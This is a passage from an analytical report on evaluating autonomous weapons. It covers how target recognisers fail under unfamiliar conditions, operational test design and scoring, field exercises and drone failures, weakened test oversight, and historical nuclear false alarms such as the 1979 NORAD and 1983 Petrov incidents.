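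The most worrying result for a weapon comes from gaps in the training images. Shaya trained a network on images of 30 vehicle types at both 15° and 60°, but on images of ten other types only at 15°. At 60°, the network recognised the ten types 9.0% of the time, compared with 22.4% when no type had training images at that angle. It labelled 89.5% of the images of the ten types as one of the other 30. It scored 68.6% on those 30 types, so testing only them would have missed the problem.

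Armed forces are likely to have a library like this, with many images of their own vehicles and few of the enemy's newest ones. Shaya describes the errors as confident identifications, but the experiment counted labels, not confidence scores.

### Distance and altitude in infrared images

Infrared experiments usually report mean average precision (mAP). A detector draws a box around each object it finds and labels the object. The box counts as correct if the label is right and the box overlaps the object's true position closely enough. Average precision summarises the trade-off between missed objects and false alarms for one class, over all score thresholds. mAP is the mean of these values over all classes, on a scale from 0 to 100. An mAP of 57 does not mean the detector finds 57% of targets.

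In *YOLOatr*, Safdar, Akram and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on US Army infrared video of a T-72 tank, a troop carrier, a pickup and an SUV, filmed from 1 to 2.5 km away. The detector scored 99.6 at those distances but only 37.7 at 3 km. At 3 km, the T-72 had the highest score, 62.2, and the pickup had the lowest, 16.3. About 30% of the boxes labelled as a T-72 at that distance were wrong.

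The 99.6 probably overstates the detector's ability at the familiar distances. The army recorded one minute-long video of each vehicle at each distance by day and another by night, so many test frames came from a fraction of a second before or after a training frame. An extra 500 metres therefore probably reduced the detector's performance by less than the measured drop.

In *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*, Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026) tested a detector on infrared images from drones. It scored 63.3 on the three data sets it had trained on, most of them filmed from 40 to 120 metres up. It scored 50.8 on an unfamiliar data set with a similar view, and 25.6 on another filmed by drones flying at 5 to 20 metres.

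An unfamiliar data set might also be harder, so the researchers trained other detectors on real infrared images from the new sets. These detectors scored 67.5 and 52.3. Unfamiliarity therefore accounts for about 27 points on the low-altitude set, or half the score of the detector trained on that set's images.

Air defenders have the reverse task of spotting drones. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (Lenhard, Kels and Koch, 2026) compared detectors across several infrared data sets, and even the best missed more than 40% of the drones. Misses were more common when the drone was very small in the image, flew in front of buildings or was about as warm as its background.

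Researchers have measured the effects of season and weather less well. According to *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026), existing data sets for drone detection often have too few images from different seasons and bad weather. Most of the radar images in *ATRNet-STAR* come from dry nights with little wind. None of these experiments tested the effects of smoke or battle damage, which any battlefield will have.

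### Camouflage, decoys and deception

In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026), Stein, Eker and colleagues trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle without camouflage. Its mean average precision (mAP) was 86.6 on test photographs of uncamouflaged vehicles and 56.8 on photographs of camouflaged ones. Branches and netting lowered the score more than multi-spectral covers, which hide a vehicle from several kinds of sensor. This is probably because branches and netting break up the vehicle's outline. Most photographs were close-ups from the ground in which the vehicle was clearly visible, so the main difficulty was telling similar vehicles apart. In aerial photographs, a detector might also fail to notice the vehicle.

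Recognising decoys requires a sensor that can tell materials apart. The data set in *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection* (2026) consists of camouflaged scale models, including metal and plastic versions of the same tank and missile vehicle. In one scene, the infrared detector missed a metal tank because bare metal gives off little heat radiation and reflects its surroundings. A detector that used several narrow colour bands reported plastic tanks in woodland where there were none. The overall scores combine cases of mistaking plastic for metal with other errors, so they give little indication of how often a weapon would fire on a decoy.

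An attacker can also design a pattern to defeat a detector. *When appearance and motion disagree* reports a 2026 test of this on cameras that watch for hostile uncrewed boats, using a printable pattern on the boat's hull. When the attacker had full access to the detector, the pattern hid the boat from a small detector in 6 of 33 images and from a large one in 8 of 35. Against a detector of a different design that the attacker had not used, it hid the boat in 5–8% of images. Glare and spray raised the miss rate by up to 22 percentage points.

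The pattern never made a detector label a hostile boat as harmless, but 33 images are too few to rule out a mislabelling rate of up to about 9%. The six misses in those images are compatible with a true miss rate of about 9% to 34%. A radar would still track a boat that the camera missed, so a system that compares radar and camera data could raise an alarm.

### Training on synthetic images

Armed forces rarely have enough photographs of enemy vehicles to train detectors, so engineers add computer-generated images. Detectors trained on these synthetic images often do worse on real ones. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026) calls this loss the synthetic-to-real gap. The paper also describes a study in which adding many simulated military vehicles to a small set of real photographs improved detection.

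Eker and colleagues measured how well synthetic infrared images can replace real ones. They used generative models to turn colour photographs from the two unfamiliar data sets into synthetic infrared images, then added these to the training data. The best synthetic images, combined with greyscale copies of the photographs, raised the score from 50.8 to 62.4 on the first set and from 25.6 to 41.6 on the low-altitude set. These gains were about 70% and 60%, respectively, of those from real infrared images.

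Greyscale copies alone produced about half the improvement on the first set and a third on the second, so part of the benefit came from exposing the detector to the new viewpoint rather than from imitating heat. A colour photograph can't show whether an engine is warm. One generator made the detector worse because it sometimes moved the vehicles and left their labels on empty road.

Stein and colleagues used an image editor to paint camouflage onto their training photographs, which raised the score on real camouflage from 56.8 to 69.9. Laying black bars over the photographs raised it to 62.6. The editor drew branches and nets well, but its multi-spectral covers did not help until the researchers tuned it on 14 examples. An enemy's newest camouflage is also likely to be missing from an editor's training data.

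### What narrows the gap

Training on more varied data helps a great deal with some changes in the input, which is the best case for optimism. SARATR-X is a radar recogniser that was pretrained on about 180,000 radar images. *ATRNet-STAR* compares it with HiViT, a network of the same design without that pretraining.

| What differs between training and test | HiViT, accuracy | SARATR-X, accuracy |
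|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.8% | 96.4% |
| Radar frequency band | 70.7% | 89.2% |
| Polarisation (orientation of the radar waves) | 67.1% | 84.6% |
| Depression angle | 31.4% | 39.9% |
| Direction the vehicle faces | 22.8% | 26.4% |
| Surroundings | 15.8% | 19.5% |

The extra data nearly solved the problem of a changed frequency band but barely helped with new surroundings. Shaya found that SARATR-X relied on the background even more than a network first trained on ordinary photographs did.

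Newer and larger networks give mixed results. In *ATRNet-STAR*, the newer ConvNeXt scored higher than the older VGG16 at new depression angles (43.1% versus 33.2%) but lower in new surroundings (16.5% versus 21.6%). Lenhard and colleagues tested one family of detectors with 3 to 44 million weights and found that the choice of training data mattered more than size or generation. Hofmeijer and colleagues report that even large foundation models, which are trained on huge general datasets, lose accuracy on unfamiliar images.

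Combining several sensors helps moderately. In the experiment with camouflaged models, the system used three detectors and normally accepted a target only if at least two agreed. This raised mean average precision (mAP) from 77.2 for the best single sensor to 82.7, and the share of vehicles found from 62% to 70%. The share of detections that were wrong also rose slightly, from about 8% to 10%. A weapon that fired on each detection would therefore have hit more vehicles, but a slightly larger share of its shots would have been false engagements.

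Training on real images of the new condition worked best, doubling the score on Eker and colleagues' low-altitude set. But an army usually gets such images only after encountering the condition. A force that flies drones every day can collect them and retrain its software, but a missile stored for five years will face the enemy's new netting with software trained before it was stored.

### A component without its crew

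A fielded weapon may do better than these laboratory figures suggest. The experiments test only a recogniser on stored images, whereas a drone can combine many images taken as it approaches a vehicle. The drone's crew decides where and when to launch it, and may know from other sources that only enemy vehicles are in the area. Armed forces can also train recognisers on secret images that these researchers did not have.

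A weapon may also do worse in the field than in these experiments, because the researchers did not test the effects of a jammed radio link, a seeker stored in a damp container or a tired soldier checking the label. Testers also cannot convert a loss of 30 points of mAP into a number of buses attacked, because mAP averages over all confidence thresholds while a weapon uses only one, and the number also depends on how many buses are nearby. To estimate that number, they have to give the complete weapon to a crew and count what it attacks.

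## Range tests and field exercises: what they find and what they leave out

In an operational test, soldiers use the whole weapon, with its radios, batteries and software, against people who are trying to beat them. This finds faults that tests on stored images cannot, such as a battery that will not charge in the heat. It also leaves things out, mostly because the test has to avoid injuring anyone.

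### From the plan to the report

Each US armed service has an agency that runs its operational tests. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) approves the test plans for major programmes and reports the results to Congress.

The planners start with a question about a mission, such as whether a scout platoon with the drone can stop a company of armoured vehicles. They then decide what counts as success and which conditions to vary. Suppose they choose five: day or night, jamming on or off, targets moving or parked, targets bare or under nets, and ground open or built-up. That makes 32 combinations, and the budget pays for 48 flights.

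Planners who use design of experiments would pick 16 of the 32 combinations, balanced so that each condition is present in half of them, and fly each one three times. Every flight then counts towards all five comparisons. The effect of jamming, for instance, is estimated by comparing 24 jammed flights with 24 unjammed ones. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) recommends such designs to get the most information from scarce resources.

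Even 48 flights give only rough estimates. If the drone hits its target on 20 of the 24 unjammed flights and 12 of the 24 jammed ones, jamming clearly lowers its hit rate, but the true drop could be anywhere from about 8 to 58 percentage points. Only six of the flights combine jamming, nets and darkness. If all six succeed, the testers can claim with 95% confidence only that the drone fails less than about 39% of the time in those conditions.

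The crews are ordinary soldiers with the training that later units will get. For major systems, US law bars the manufacturer's employees from taking part in the test unless the military also plans to use them in war. Another unit plays the enemy. Nobody may fire live weapons at occupied vehicles, so testers use lasers, umpires or computers to determine which shots would have killed, and instruments to record everyone's position.

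After the flights, a panel assigns a cause to each failure, and some causes remove a flight from the count. This scoring can change the result more than the flying does. Suppose 34 of the 48 flights succeed. Of the other 14, range controllers recalled two because a helicopter needed the airspace, soldiers made mistakes on three, the drone overheated on five, and it missed its target or attacked the wrong thing on four.

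| What the panel leaves out of the count | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 34 of 48 | 71% |
| The recalls | 34 of 46 | 74% |
| The recalls and the soldiers' mistakes | 34 of 43 | 79% |
| The recalls, the mistakes and the overheating | 34 of 38 | 89% |

Leaving out the recalls seems fair, but the soldiers' mistakes should count, because soldiers will make them in war too. Whether the five flights with overheating should count depends on the drone's operational design domain, the stated conditions in which it is designed to work. If that domain excludes hot deserts, the panel can drop those flights, but then commanders shouldn't rely on the drone there.

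After the tests, DOT&E judges whether the weapon is effective, suitable, survivable and lethal. "Effective" roughly means that a unit can accomplish its mission with the weapon, and "suitable" that troops can operate it and keep it running. Testers survey the crews about workload, fatigue and frustration, and DOT&E says a survey is often the only way to evaluate these. The survey is important for a weapon with an automatic mode because, if the crews distrusted that mode and left it switched off, the test produced almost no evidence about it, however many flights went well.

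### What a range leaves out, and which way the result leans

DOT&E accepts that live testing across every combat scenario is "simply not feasible". Some omissions make a weapon look better than it is and others make it look worse, so a commander can't correct for them by subtracting a fixed amount from its test score.

Safety rules can make a weapon look better or worse in an exercise than it would in war. In a simulated attack, a "kill" usually means that the drone reached the right vehicle, while engineers test the fuse and warhead separately. If the drone arrives on 80% of flights and the warhead works on 90% of arrivals, the weapon destroys 72% of its targets, but the exercise score is 80%. A safety officer can usually also stop a flight that is heading for the wrong thing. Unless the testers count each such stop as a false engagement, the results leave out the errors that the officer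 prevented. The rules can also make a drone look worse by keeping it near its launch point or bringing it down early.

Testers are allowed to jam signals only in certain places and at certain times, so most flights take place without jamming. This makes any weapon that depends on a radio link or satellite navigation look more reliable than it would be under jamming. It may also bias comparisons with remotely piloted weapons against autonomous ones, since the main reason to want autonomy is that it still works when the link is gone. The jammers may also be out of date. DOT&E calls for "significant and sustained investments" so that ranges can imitate enemy systems that use newer technology, including electronic warfare and AI.

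The shortage of civilians probably causes the largest error for a weapon that selects its own targets. Suppose the testers park 20 civilian vehicles in the valley, and the drone passes all 20 on each of its 48 flights without attacking any. If those 960 passes were independent, the testers could be 95% confident that the drone would attack fewer than about 0.3% of the civilian vehicles it meets, which still allows about three attacks in a district with 1,000 of them.

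But repeated passes over the same van are not independent. If the real sample is the 20 vehicles, the test supports only the claim that the drone would attack fewer than about 14% of civilian vehicles. Testers could do better by flying fewer passes over many more kinds of vehicle. Even then, the vehicles would be parked or driven where the range staff directed.

A short test is likely to miss a rare failure. If a drone makes a false engagement on one flight in 200, a test of 48 flights has a 79% chance of recording none.

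A recogniser trained on footage from a test range may score well there partly because it has learned the range. Armies return to the same few ranges year after year, and makers film there. The radar networks described earlier could often identify a vehicle from the ground around it. The range may also differ from the terrain of the next war. Trimble's *U.S. Army Drone Dominance Vision Meets Reality In Training Exercises* contrasts the scrub of Fort Irwin, the Army's desert training centre in California, with the rolling steppe of eastern Ukraine. A desert has few trees and buildings to hide a tank, which makes recognition easier, but it is much harder on batteries.

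Armies have made real progress on only one omission, the lack of an unscripted enemy. The trained opposing force at Fort Irwin can act freely. *10,000 troops test drones, AI in Mojave exercise*, in Hürriyet Daily News, reports that Brigadier Karen Peek, a British commander who exercised against it in July 2026, found this more demanding than a scripted simulation. But the opposing soldiers still have to obey the safety rules and can't shoot down a drone with live ammunition.

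### Project Convergence, July 2026

Peek's exercise, Project Convergence-Capstone 6, ran from 20 to 29 July 2026. Nearly 10,000 troops from the United States and four allies evaluated more than 90 technologies, concepts and formations. It was an experiment, not a formal operational test of any one weapon, but it shared many features with such tests, including ordinary soldiers, jamming and an opponent who could improvise.

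The heat did a lot of damage, according to a critical account that The Wall Street Journal published in October and the Chinese news site 凤凰网 retells in *奔向AI战争的美军，掉线了？* (2026). With the temperature near 43°C, servers overheated, and batteries ran flat and would not recharge. Soldiers laid T-shirts soaked in ice water over failing antennas. An attack drone made by Anduril, a US defence start-up, was supposed to circle in the air, but the sun forced it down. Its operator, Sergeant Ramontez Bennett, said that a gust could send it into a hillside, and it lost its signal behind ridges.

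An Anduril spokesman said the company had already tested the drone in hot and cold conditions. Those tests evidently did not stop the problem from reaching soldiers, possibly in part because of how soldiers flew the drone. In DefenseScoop's *More reach, more to carry, more to learn* (2026), Bennett said that the drone, a Bolt-M, overheated if it stayed in the air too long, and that hovering to look for targets was a problem, so he had to keep it moving. A test in which the drone takes off, flies to a target and lands could miss this, even on an equally hot day. Anduril says it is now speeding up changes to the hardware, software and operating procedures.

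Other equipment kept working, including a water-cooled Perimeter 8 drone that operated by day and night and a Shadow drone that kept its connection while the opposing force tried to jam it. One scout team said it had not crashed a drone since it started using a tripod antenna. When jammers disturbed their video, soldiers flew higher until the picture cleared, though in a war that could make a drone easier to see and shoot at. A lieutenant who had lost two of his armoured vehicles hid the rest of his platoon in a valley and used a drone to "destroy" enemy vehicles as they drove past.

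Soldiers and manufacturers disagreed about several of the failures. One crew waited a long time for a battery to charge, then took another 10 minutes to launch a drone made by Theiss UAV Solutions. Ukrainian soldiers launch a drone of similar size in under a minute. Shawn Theiss, the company's founder, said that three minutes is normal, that the drones in the exercise were more than three years old, and that untrained soldiers or another firm's radio could have caused delays. A soldier also reported that Teledyne's Rogue 1 drone took up to 10 minutes to assemble and had a 30-second lag. Teledyne called the report of the lag "suspect" and said it had had very little time to train the operators.

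The Army had kept the makers out of the training area so that soldiers would fight without their help. This is good practice for the reasons given above, but it left nobody from the company there to work out whether a drone was faulty or its operator was new to it. The distinction matters less to a commander than to the maker, because an army that gives its soldiers new drones and little training in wartime will get the same delays.

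Safety rules also affected the results. Anduril gives the Bolt-M a range of more than 12 miles, but Bennett had flown it less than half that far. DefenseScoop attributes the short flights partly to shared airspace. Soldiers had limited time before another aircraft needed the airspace, so they chose to make more flights, each over a shorter distance. At one point, a swarm of five small drones had to turn back because three helicopters carrying senior Army officials had entered the same airspace.

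The exercise provides little evidence about autonomous weapons. The Journal reports that soldiers flew without full autonomy or any help from AI. DefenseScoop describes somewhat more automation, including drones that could track a target and software that let one soldier fly three at once. But the soldiers it interviewed identified the targets themselves and decided which to strike, and the military required a person to take part in each AI-enabled decision with the Bolt-M. Any attack on the wrong vehicle would have been a soldier's mistake, so the exercise can't be used to estimate how often a weapon would make a false engagement on its own.

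The July test covered everything that has to work before target selection matters. If a drone fails to reach the target area on 3 flights in 10, even perfect target recognition can't raise its success rate above 70%. Neither account includes the number of flights or failures in July, so the public can't calculate this limit. The Army Test and Evaluation Command concentrated on a new command network, and its evaluators compared soldiers' complaints with the system's digital logs. In August the command said it was still working on the results and had nothing to share.

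### Anduril's failed tests and what they prove

The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (November 2025) described several failures of Anduril's systems that year, which The Daily Upside summarises in *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*. In May, more than a dozen uncrewed boats running Anduril's Lattice software stopped in the water during a Navy exercise because they were not following their instructions. In August, a mechanical problem damaged the engine of an uncrewed fighter jet before a planned test flight, and an interceptor drone crashed in Oregon and started a fire that burned 22 acres (about 9 hectares).

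The Reuters report *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* describes two more failures, both in November 2025. An Air Force plane released an Altius drone over Florida to test whether it could take flight, and the drone dived 8,000 feet into the ground. Shortly afterwards, another Altius spiralled down in a separate test.

The boats are the most instructive case, because more than a dozen stopped during one exercise. Law in Action, a blog hostile to the company, adds in *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* that the Navy was trying to launch 30 boats, that the idle ones became a possible hazard to other vessels, and that crews were towing them to shore until 9 the next morning. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. When a boat's software can't determine what to do, stopping is sensible in open water but less so among other ships, and in front of an enemy it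 makes the boat a stationary target. Whatever the cause, so many stops in one exercise look statistically much more like one common-cause failure than a dozen separate ones, and a test of a single boat could not have shown how many would stop together.

Anduril replied that it does fail a lot, and that the reported cases were a "tiny fraction" of thousands of tests. It also accused its competitors of supplying the stories. *Crashed Drones From Defense Startup Highlight American Ingenuity, Not Failure*, in the conservative Daily Wire, defends the company and quotes it as calling failures "intentional" opportunities to learn. The article cites Cold War programmes that began badly, such as the Thor missile, one of which exploded just off its launch pad in 1957, and the CIA's Corona spy satellites, which failed 12 times before one returned usable film.

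The company's argument is a sound defence of developmental testing but much weaker evidence that the finished weapon is reliable. A company that never crashes a prototype is probably testing too gently, and a crash on a range does far less harm than one in a war. But a "tiny fraction" of thousands of tests can't be turned into a failure rate unless the company says what the tests were, since a software check at a desk and a launch from an aircraft are both tests. The comparison with the Corona spy satellites also doesn't hold for false engagements. When film came back, everyone could see that Corona finally worked. No single result can show that a weapon will almost never attack a bus, because one that does so once in 1,000 flights and one that does so once in 100,000 will look identical for a long time.

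Other makers have had similar trouble. *US Navy's drone fleet project, aimed to counter China*, a Reuters report carried by TRT World, describes two Navy tests in 2025. In one, a drone boat stalled, and while officials were trying to fix the software, another company's drone boat hit it and vaulted over its deck. In the other, a drone boat suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized, and its captain was rescued from the water. A person with direct knowledge blamed software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and another supplier's autonomy software. Such communication faults appear only when the parts are combined, which is a strong reason to test whole systems.

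Public figures sometimes allow a rough estimate of a failure rate. Reuters, in *Drone crashes and severed fingers at a Silicon Valley startup* (2026), found that the V-BAT, a drone made by Shield AI, had crashed more than 50 times in 18 months. The company answered that the drone had flown 18,000 hours since 2019. The two figures cover different periods, but together they give a minimum crash rate. If all 18,000 hours had fallen within those 18 months, the drone would have crashed about once every 360 hours. Some of the hours came earlier, so the recent rate was presumably higher. Shield AI says mishaps are common for a drone of this kind. The rate covers only crashes and is not evidence about target selection.

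### Who checks the tests

A weapon's manufacturer has an interest in how a panel scores its failures, and so does a military service that has already announced a purchase. Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) as an independent check on both. On 27 May 2025, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the office to drop every function that was redundant or not required by law, and to cut its civilian staff.

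The department has a serious case for moving faster. Hegseth has told it to stop pursuing technical perfection and to buy products that are good enough to use now. Drones and countermeasures change so quickly that a weapon that spends three years in testing may face an enemy who has already adapted, and by then the test results will also be out of date. DOT&E itself now wants to "greatly reduce, if not eliminate" the separation between makers' tests, developmental tests and operational tests. It argues that involving testers early catches faults while they are still cheap to fix, and it plans to use data from every stage, including a weapon's first operations.

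When flights are few, it makes sense to use data from the maker's flights too. But those data come from earlier versions of the weapon, from conditions the maker chose and often from the maker's own crews, so 500 of the maker's flights may add less information than 50 by soldiers against an opponent. Experienced staff with no stake in the result have to decide how much weight the maker's data deserve.

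The Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, examined the effect of the cuts in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The report concludes that the reorganisation streamlined some processes but reduced the testing office's capacity to oversee the 173 programmes on its 2025 list. Officers who assess individual programmes told the auditors that they had to take on more programmes, programmes in unfamiliar fields, or both. They warned of a greater risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented shortcomings. A stoppage on a support contract also disrupted the testing office's access to test data for about two months.

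These are mostly the views of people whose colleagues lost their jobs, and the auditors do not identify any weapon that went into service with a missed fault. It is also early to look for such a weapon, since a fault missed in testing may not appear until combat.

Several of the officers' concerns are about what the office may stop overseeing. Many new systems now go through the middle tier of acquisition, a faster route for prototyping and fielding. The officers worried that the services could use it to avoid some operational and live-fire tests. In its covering letter, GAO asks whether an explicit requirement is needed to ensure that the office oversees such programmes in some form.

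The department's AI strategy of January 2026 created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive test requirements not set by statute. The testing rules in Directive 3000.09 are department policy, so the board appears able to waive them too. The law requires operational testing mainly for major programmes, which are the expensive ones. Cheap attack drones are among the weapons most likely to select their own targets, but they will often cost too little to qualify. Their testing therefore depends heavily on rules that the department can set aside by itself.

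## The operating record of nuclear warning and command systems

A system's years in service also produce evidence, usually far more than its tests did. Nuclear warning systems have run day and night for decades, and the United States has declassified much about their errors. People decide whether to launch anything, so these systems are not autonomous weapons. But they automate much of the judgment about whether an attack is under way, and people may have only minutes to act on the result.

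### From a sensor to a decision

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) describes how the American warning chain worked. The Senate Armed Services Committee had asked Hart and Goldwater, both senators, to investigate two false alarms.

Satellites detect the heat of a missile's motor shortly after launch, and radars then track the missile. Other heat sources can look like a motor, but they are unlikely to also produce the radar echo of an object in flight, so each kind of sensor checks the other.

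The data went to computers inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, the headquarters of the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD). NORAD sent its analysis to three other command posts: the Pentagon, the Pentagon's reserve post in Maryland, and the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. The satellites and the newest radars for spotting submarine-launched missiles also sent data directly to all four posts. An officer at SAC could therefore compare two displays of the same attack, one from NORAD and one straight from the sensors.

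If the data looked threatening or ambiguous, duty officers at the four posts held a missile display conference by telephone. If the threat seemed possible, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and started protective steps such as preparing command aircraft for take-off. A missile attack conference would bring in the president. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and a submarine-launched one can take much less.

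| Type of conference | 1979 | January–June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

Officers therefore held about seven conferences a day. Every routine conference followed either a real signal picked up by a sensor or a change to the sensors. The causes of the four threat assessments were a piece of an old rocket falling out of orbit, test data, a Soviet training launch of four missiles, and a faulty chip.

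Every conference in this record tested whether officers would recognise a harmless signal, but none tested whether the system would detect and report a mass attack. Soviet test launches showed that the satellites could detect real missiles, and engineers could feed a simulated attack into the computers. But nobody could test the system against a thousand missiles fired at once while the radars were being destroyed, which is what Hart and Goldwater thought an attack might involve. Designers made the sensors sensitive enough not to miss a launch and accepted that this would cause many false alarms.

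### 9 November 1979: test data on live screens

In 1979 NORAD was still developing its new computer system, 427M, and was testing software on the system that provided live warnings. On 9 November, data from a simulated Soviet attack reached the live displays. The screens showed 1,400 missiles approaching, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute.

Harold Brown, the defence secretary, explained the alarm to President Carter in a memo included in Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), a White House file. NORAD's staff could not tell at once that the attack was simulated, since a good simulation has to look like a real attack. The Pentagon called a threat assessment conference. Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, but he was not on board.

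Officers at SAC and the Pentagon caught the error because they had direct lines from the sensors. In less than a minute, they noticed details that did not fit a real attack. For example, NORAD's display showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles, but the radars that should have detected them were working normally and showed none. Brown wrote that officials had conclusively judged the attack false within six minutes of the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* puts the interval at eight minutes and adds that test data reached the live system for three minutes.

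Accounts also differ on how strongly the armed forces reacted. Kimball (2019) writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that nobody had ordered a higher alert level for nuclear forces. Brown had better access to the facts, but he also had a reason to reassure the president.

Investigators never found the exact cause. After four months of tests, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that they could not reproduce the failure and did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. NORAD already knew the risk of testing on a live system. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that NORAD had earlier asked for a separate test computer, but that its superiors refused for lack of funds.

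Brown assured Carter that a new rule had "eliminated" the possibility of a recurrence by forbidding anyone to connect the test computer to the main system without advance coordination and warning. But the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) records that test data entered the system as real twice more within four months. On 5 March 1980, a new radar's computer processed a simulated missile as real. The next day, an operator in Australia set a switch wrongly and transmitted test data as real. Advance notice did not prevent these errors, but it limited their consequences. A general was monitoring each test, so people recognised both errors quickly and no forces reacted.

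### 3 and 6 June 1980: a chip and a line check

NORAD constantly sent a message to the other command posts to show that their lines were open. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. In 1980 a 46-cent chip in the equipment that assembled these messages began to fail and randomly replaced some of the zeros with 2s. The sensors and the computers that analysed their data were working properly. NORAD's staff could not see the error because they had no display of what they were sending.

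*Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (Podvig, 2023) reconstructs the events from declassified documents. On 28 May, SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and the reserve post's display briefly showed 9,000. The chip's tendency to write 2s does not explain the second number. NORAD began a technical investigation, but nobody called a conference. The longer alarm began at about 2:25 a.m. on 3 June.

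| Minutes after the first display | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's display showed 2 submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later 200 |
| 2 | SAC sent bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| 3 | NORAD reported that no sensor had detected a launch |
| 4 | SAC's display had cleared, and the crews shut down their engines but stayed aboard |
| 6 | SAC's display showed 2,020 land-based missiles |
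| 12 | The Pentagon's display showed 200 submarine-launched missiles |
| 14 | The Pentagon's duty officer called a missile display conference |
| 15 | NORAD judged the data false |
| 24 | The duty officer called a threat assessment conference |
| 26 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off |
| 29 | NORAD formally reported that there was no threat |
| 33 | SAC ended its alert, a minute after the conference closed |

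Hart and Goldwater found that officers at every post concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors showed nothing, and the numbers differed from post to post and did not fit any pattern an attack would produce. At one point a display showed 220 missiles that had already landed.

Accounts differ on why the alarm lasted 33 minutes. Hart and Goldwater say the threat assessment conference was called to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this explanation too generous, because calling the conference set off further protective steps and put an aircraft in the air. He suggests that it might have helped if the officers' checklists had included an option for a display they did not trust and could not explain.

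NORAD then restored the computers to their 3 June configuration to try to reproduce the error. On 6 June the error returned, and SAC's display showed 2,000 land-based missiles. Two minutes later SAC again ordered its crews to start their engines, even though everyone knew by then that the system was producing false data. NORAD formally rejected the warning after three and a half minutes, and the conference ended half a minute later. SAC waited another 13 minutes to end its alert. NORAD switched to a backup computer with different hardware and software, a sensible defence against common-cause failure. Later attempts to make the suspect chip fail again did not succeed.

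### The repairs and what came after them

GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) lists the repairs. NORAD finally got a separate test facility, which cost $16 million. It replaced the line check with an ordinary communications test that did not use the attack-warning format. New programs checked that each message matched the data behind it, and a new display showed NORAD's staff what they were sending. SAC also began requiring its duty officer, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's data with data from the sensors before sending crews to their aircraft.

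The auditors expected these repairs to keep the earlier failures from recurring, but not to prevent every false report of a launch, because no system can cover all exceptions. By then 427M consisted of 84 computers running more than 10 million software instructions.

Four years later, GAO's head, Bowsher (1985), told Congress in *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* that "false events have not stopped". He gave no count, so it is unclear from his testimony whether the repairs had made them rarer. He also reported that NORAD's computers and those at the other command posts processed data differently and could produce different assessments from the same input. The Air Force had known this since 1980, and about half the differences remained. Replacing the equipment took far longer than planned. In 1989, GAO's *Attack Warning* found that no part of the modernisation was in operation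 after almost eight years of work.

### 26 September 1983: sunlight on clouds

The Soviet Union's early-warning satellite system, Oko ("eye"), entered service in late 1982 before it was fully ready, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018). Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who normally worked on its software, also took shifts at its control centre.

Petrov was in command there shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes a time of high tension, when the United States was preparing to deploy new missiles in Europe. The satellites reported one incoming American missile, then others, for a total of five (Sweeney, *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound*, 2022). Petrov's job was to tell his superiors about an attack, but he told them instead that the system was malfunctioning.

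Petrov doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he distrusted the new satellites. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* adds that the ground radars showed nothing unusual. The radar readings were weaker evidence than the American officers had in 1979 and 1980, because the radars could not have detected any missiles until some minutes later. Petrov therefore had to judge the alarm before an independent check was available. He recalled that 23 minutes passed before it was clear that nothing had happened.

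Sunlight had reflected off high clouds into the satellite's sensors at an angle that occurred around the autumn equinox. Oko had entered service late the previous year, so this was probably its first autumn equinox on duty. Months of testing in winter and spring could have missed the fault.

Nobody can test whether Petrov prevented a nuclear war, as popular accounts say he did. If he had reported an attack, other officers and the political leadership would still have had to act on the report, and Soviet planners had designed their forces mainly to absorb a strike and retaliate afterwards. But Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command, thought that leaders with only a couple of minutes to decide would have ordered retaliation.

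### Perimeter

Soviet leaders also feared that an American strike could kill everyone with the authority to order retaliation. In the 1980s they responded with Perimeter, often called the "Dead Hand". The National Security Archive describes the system, drawing on David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand*.

Perimeter could operate only under certain conditions, such as a loss of contact with the political and military leadership while nuclear weapons were exploding. Even then, a few officers in a deep bunker had to launch rockets that would transmit launch orders in flight to the nuclear missiles in their silos.

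Blair was uneasy that so few people held this power in such an automated system. With explosions reported and nobody answering the telephone, the officers in the bunker would have had little information to check whether the system was right. The requirement for explosions protected against an error like Oko's, because a false missile warning caused by sunlight could not satisfy it. Russia has not declassified Perimeter's operating record, so outsiders cannot check how often the system wrongly registered its conditions as met.

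### Normal accidents and high reliability

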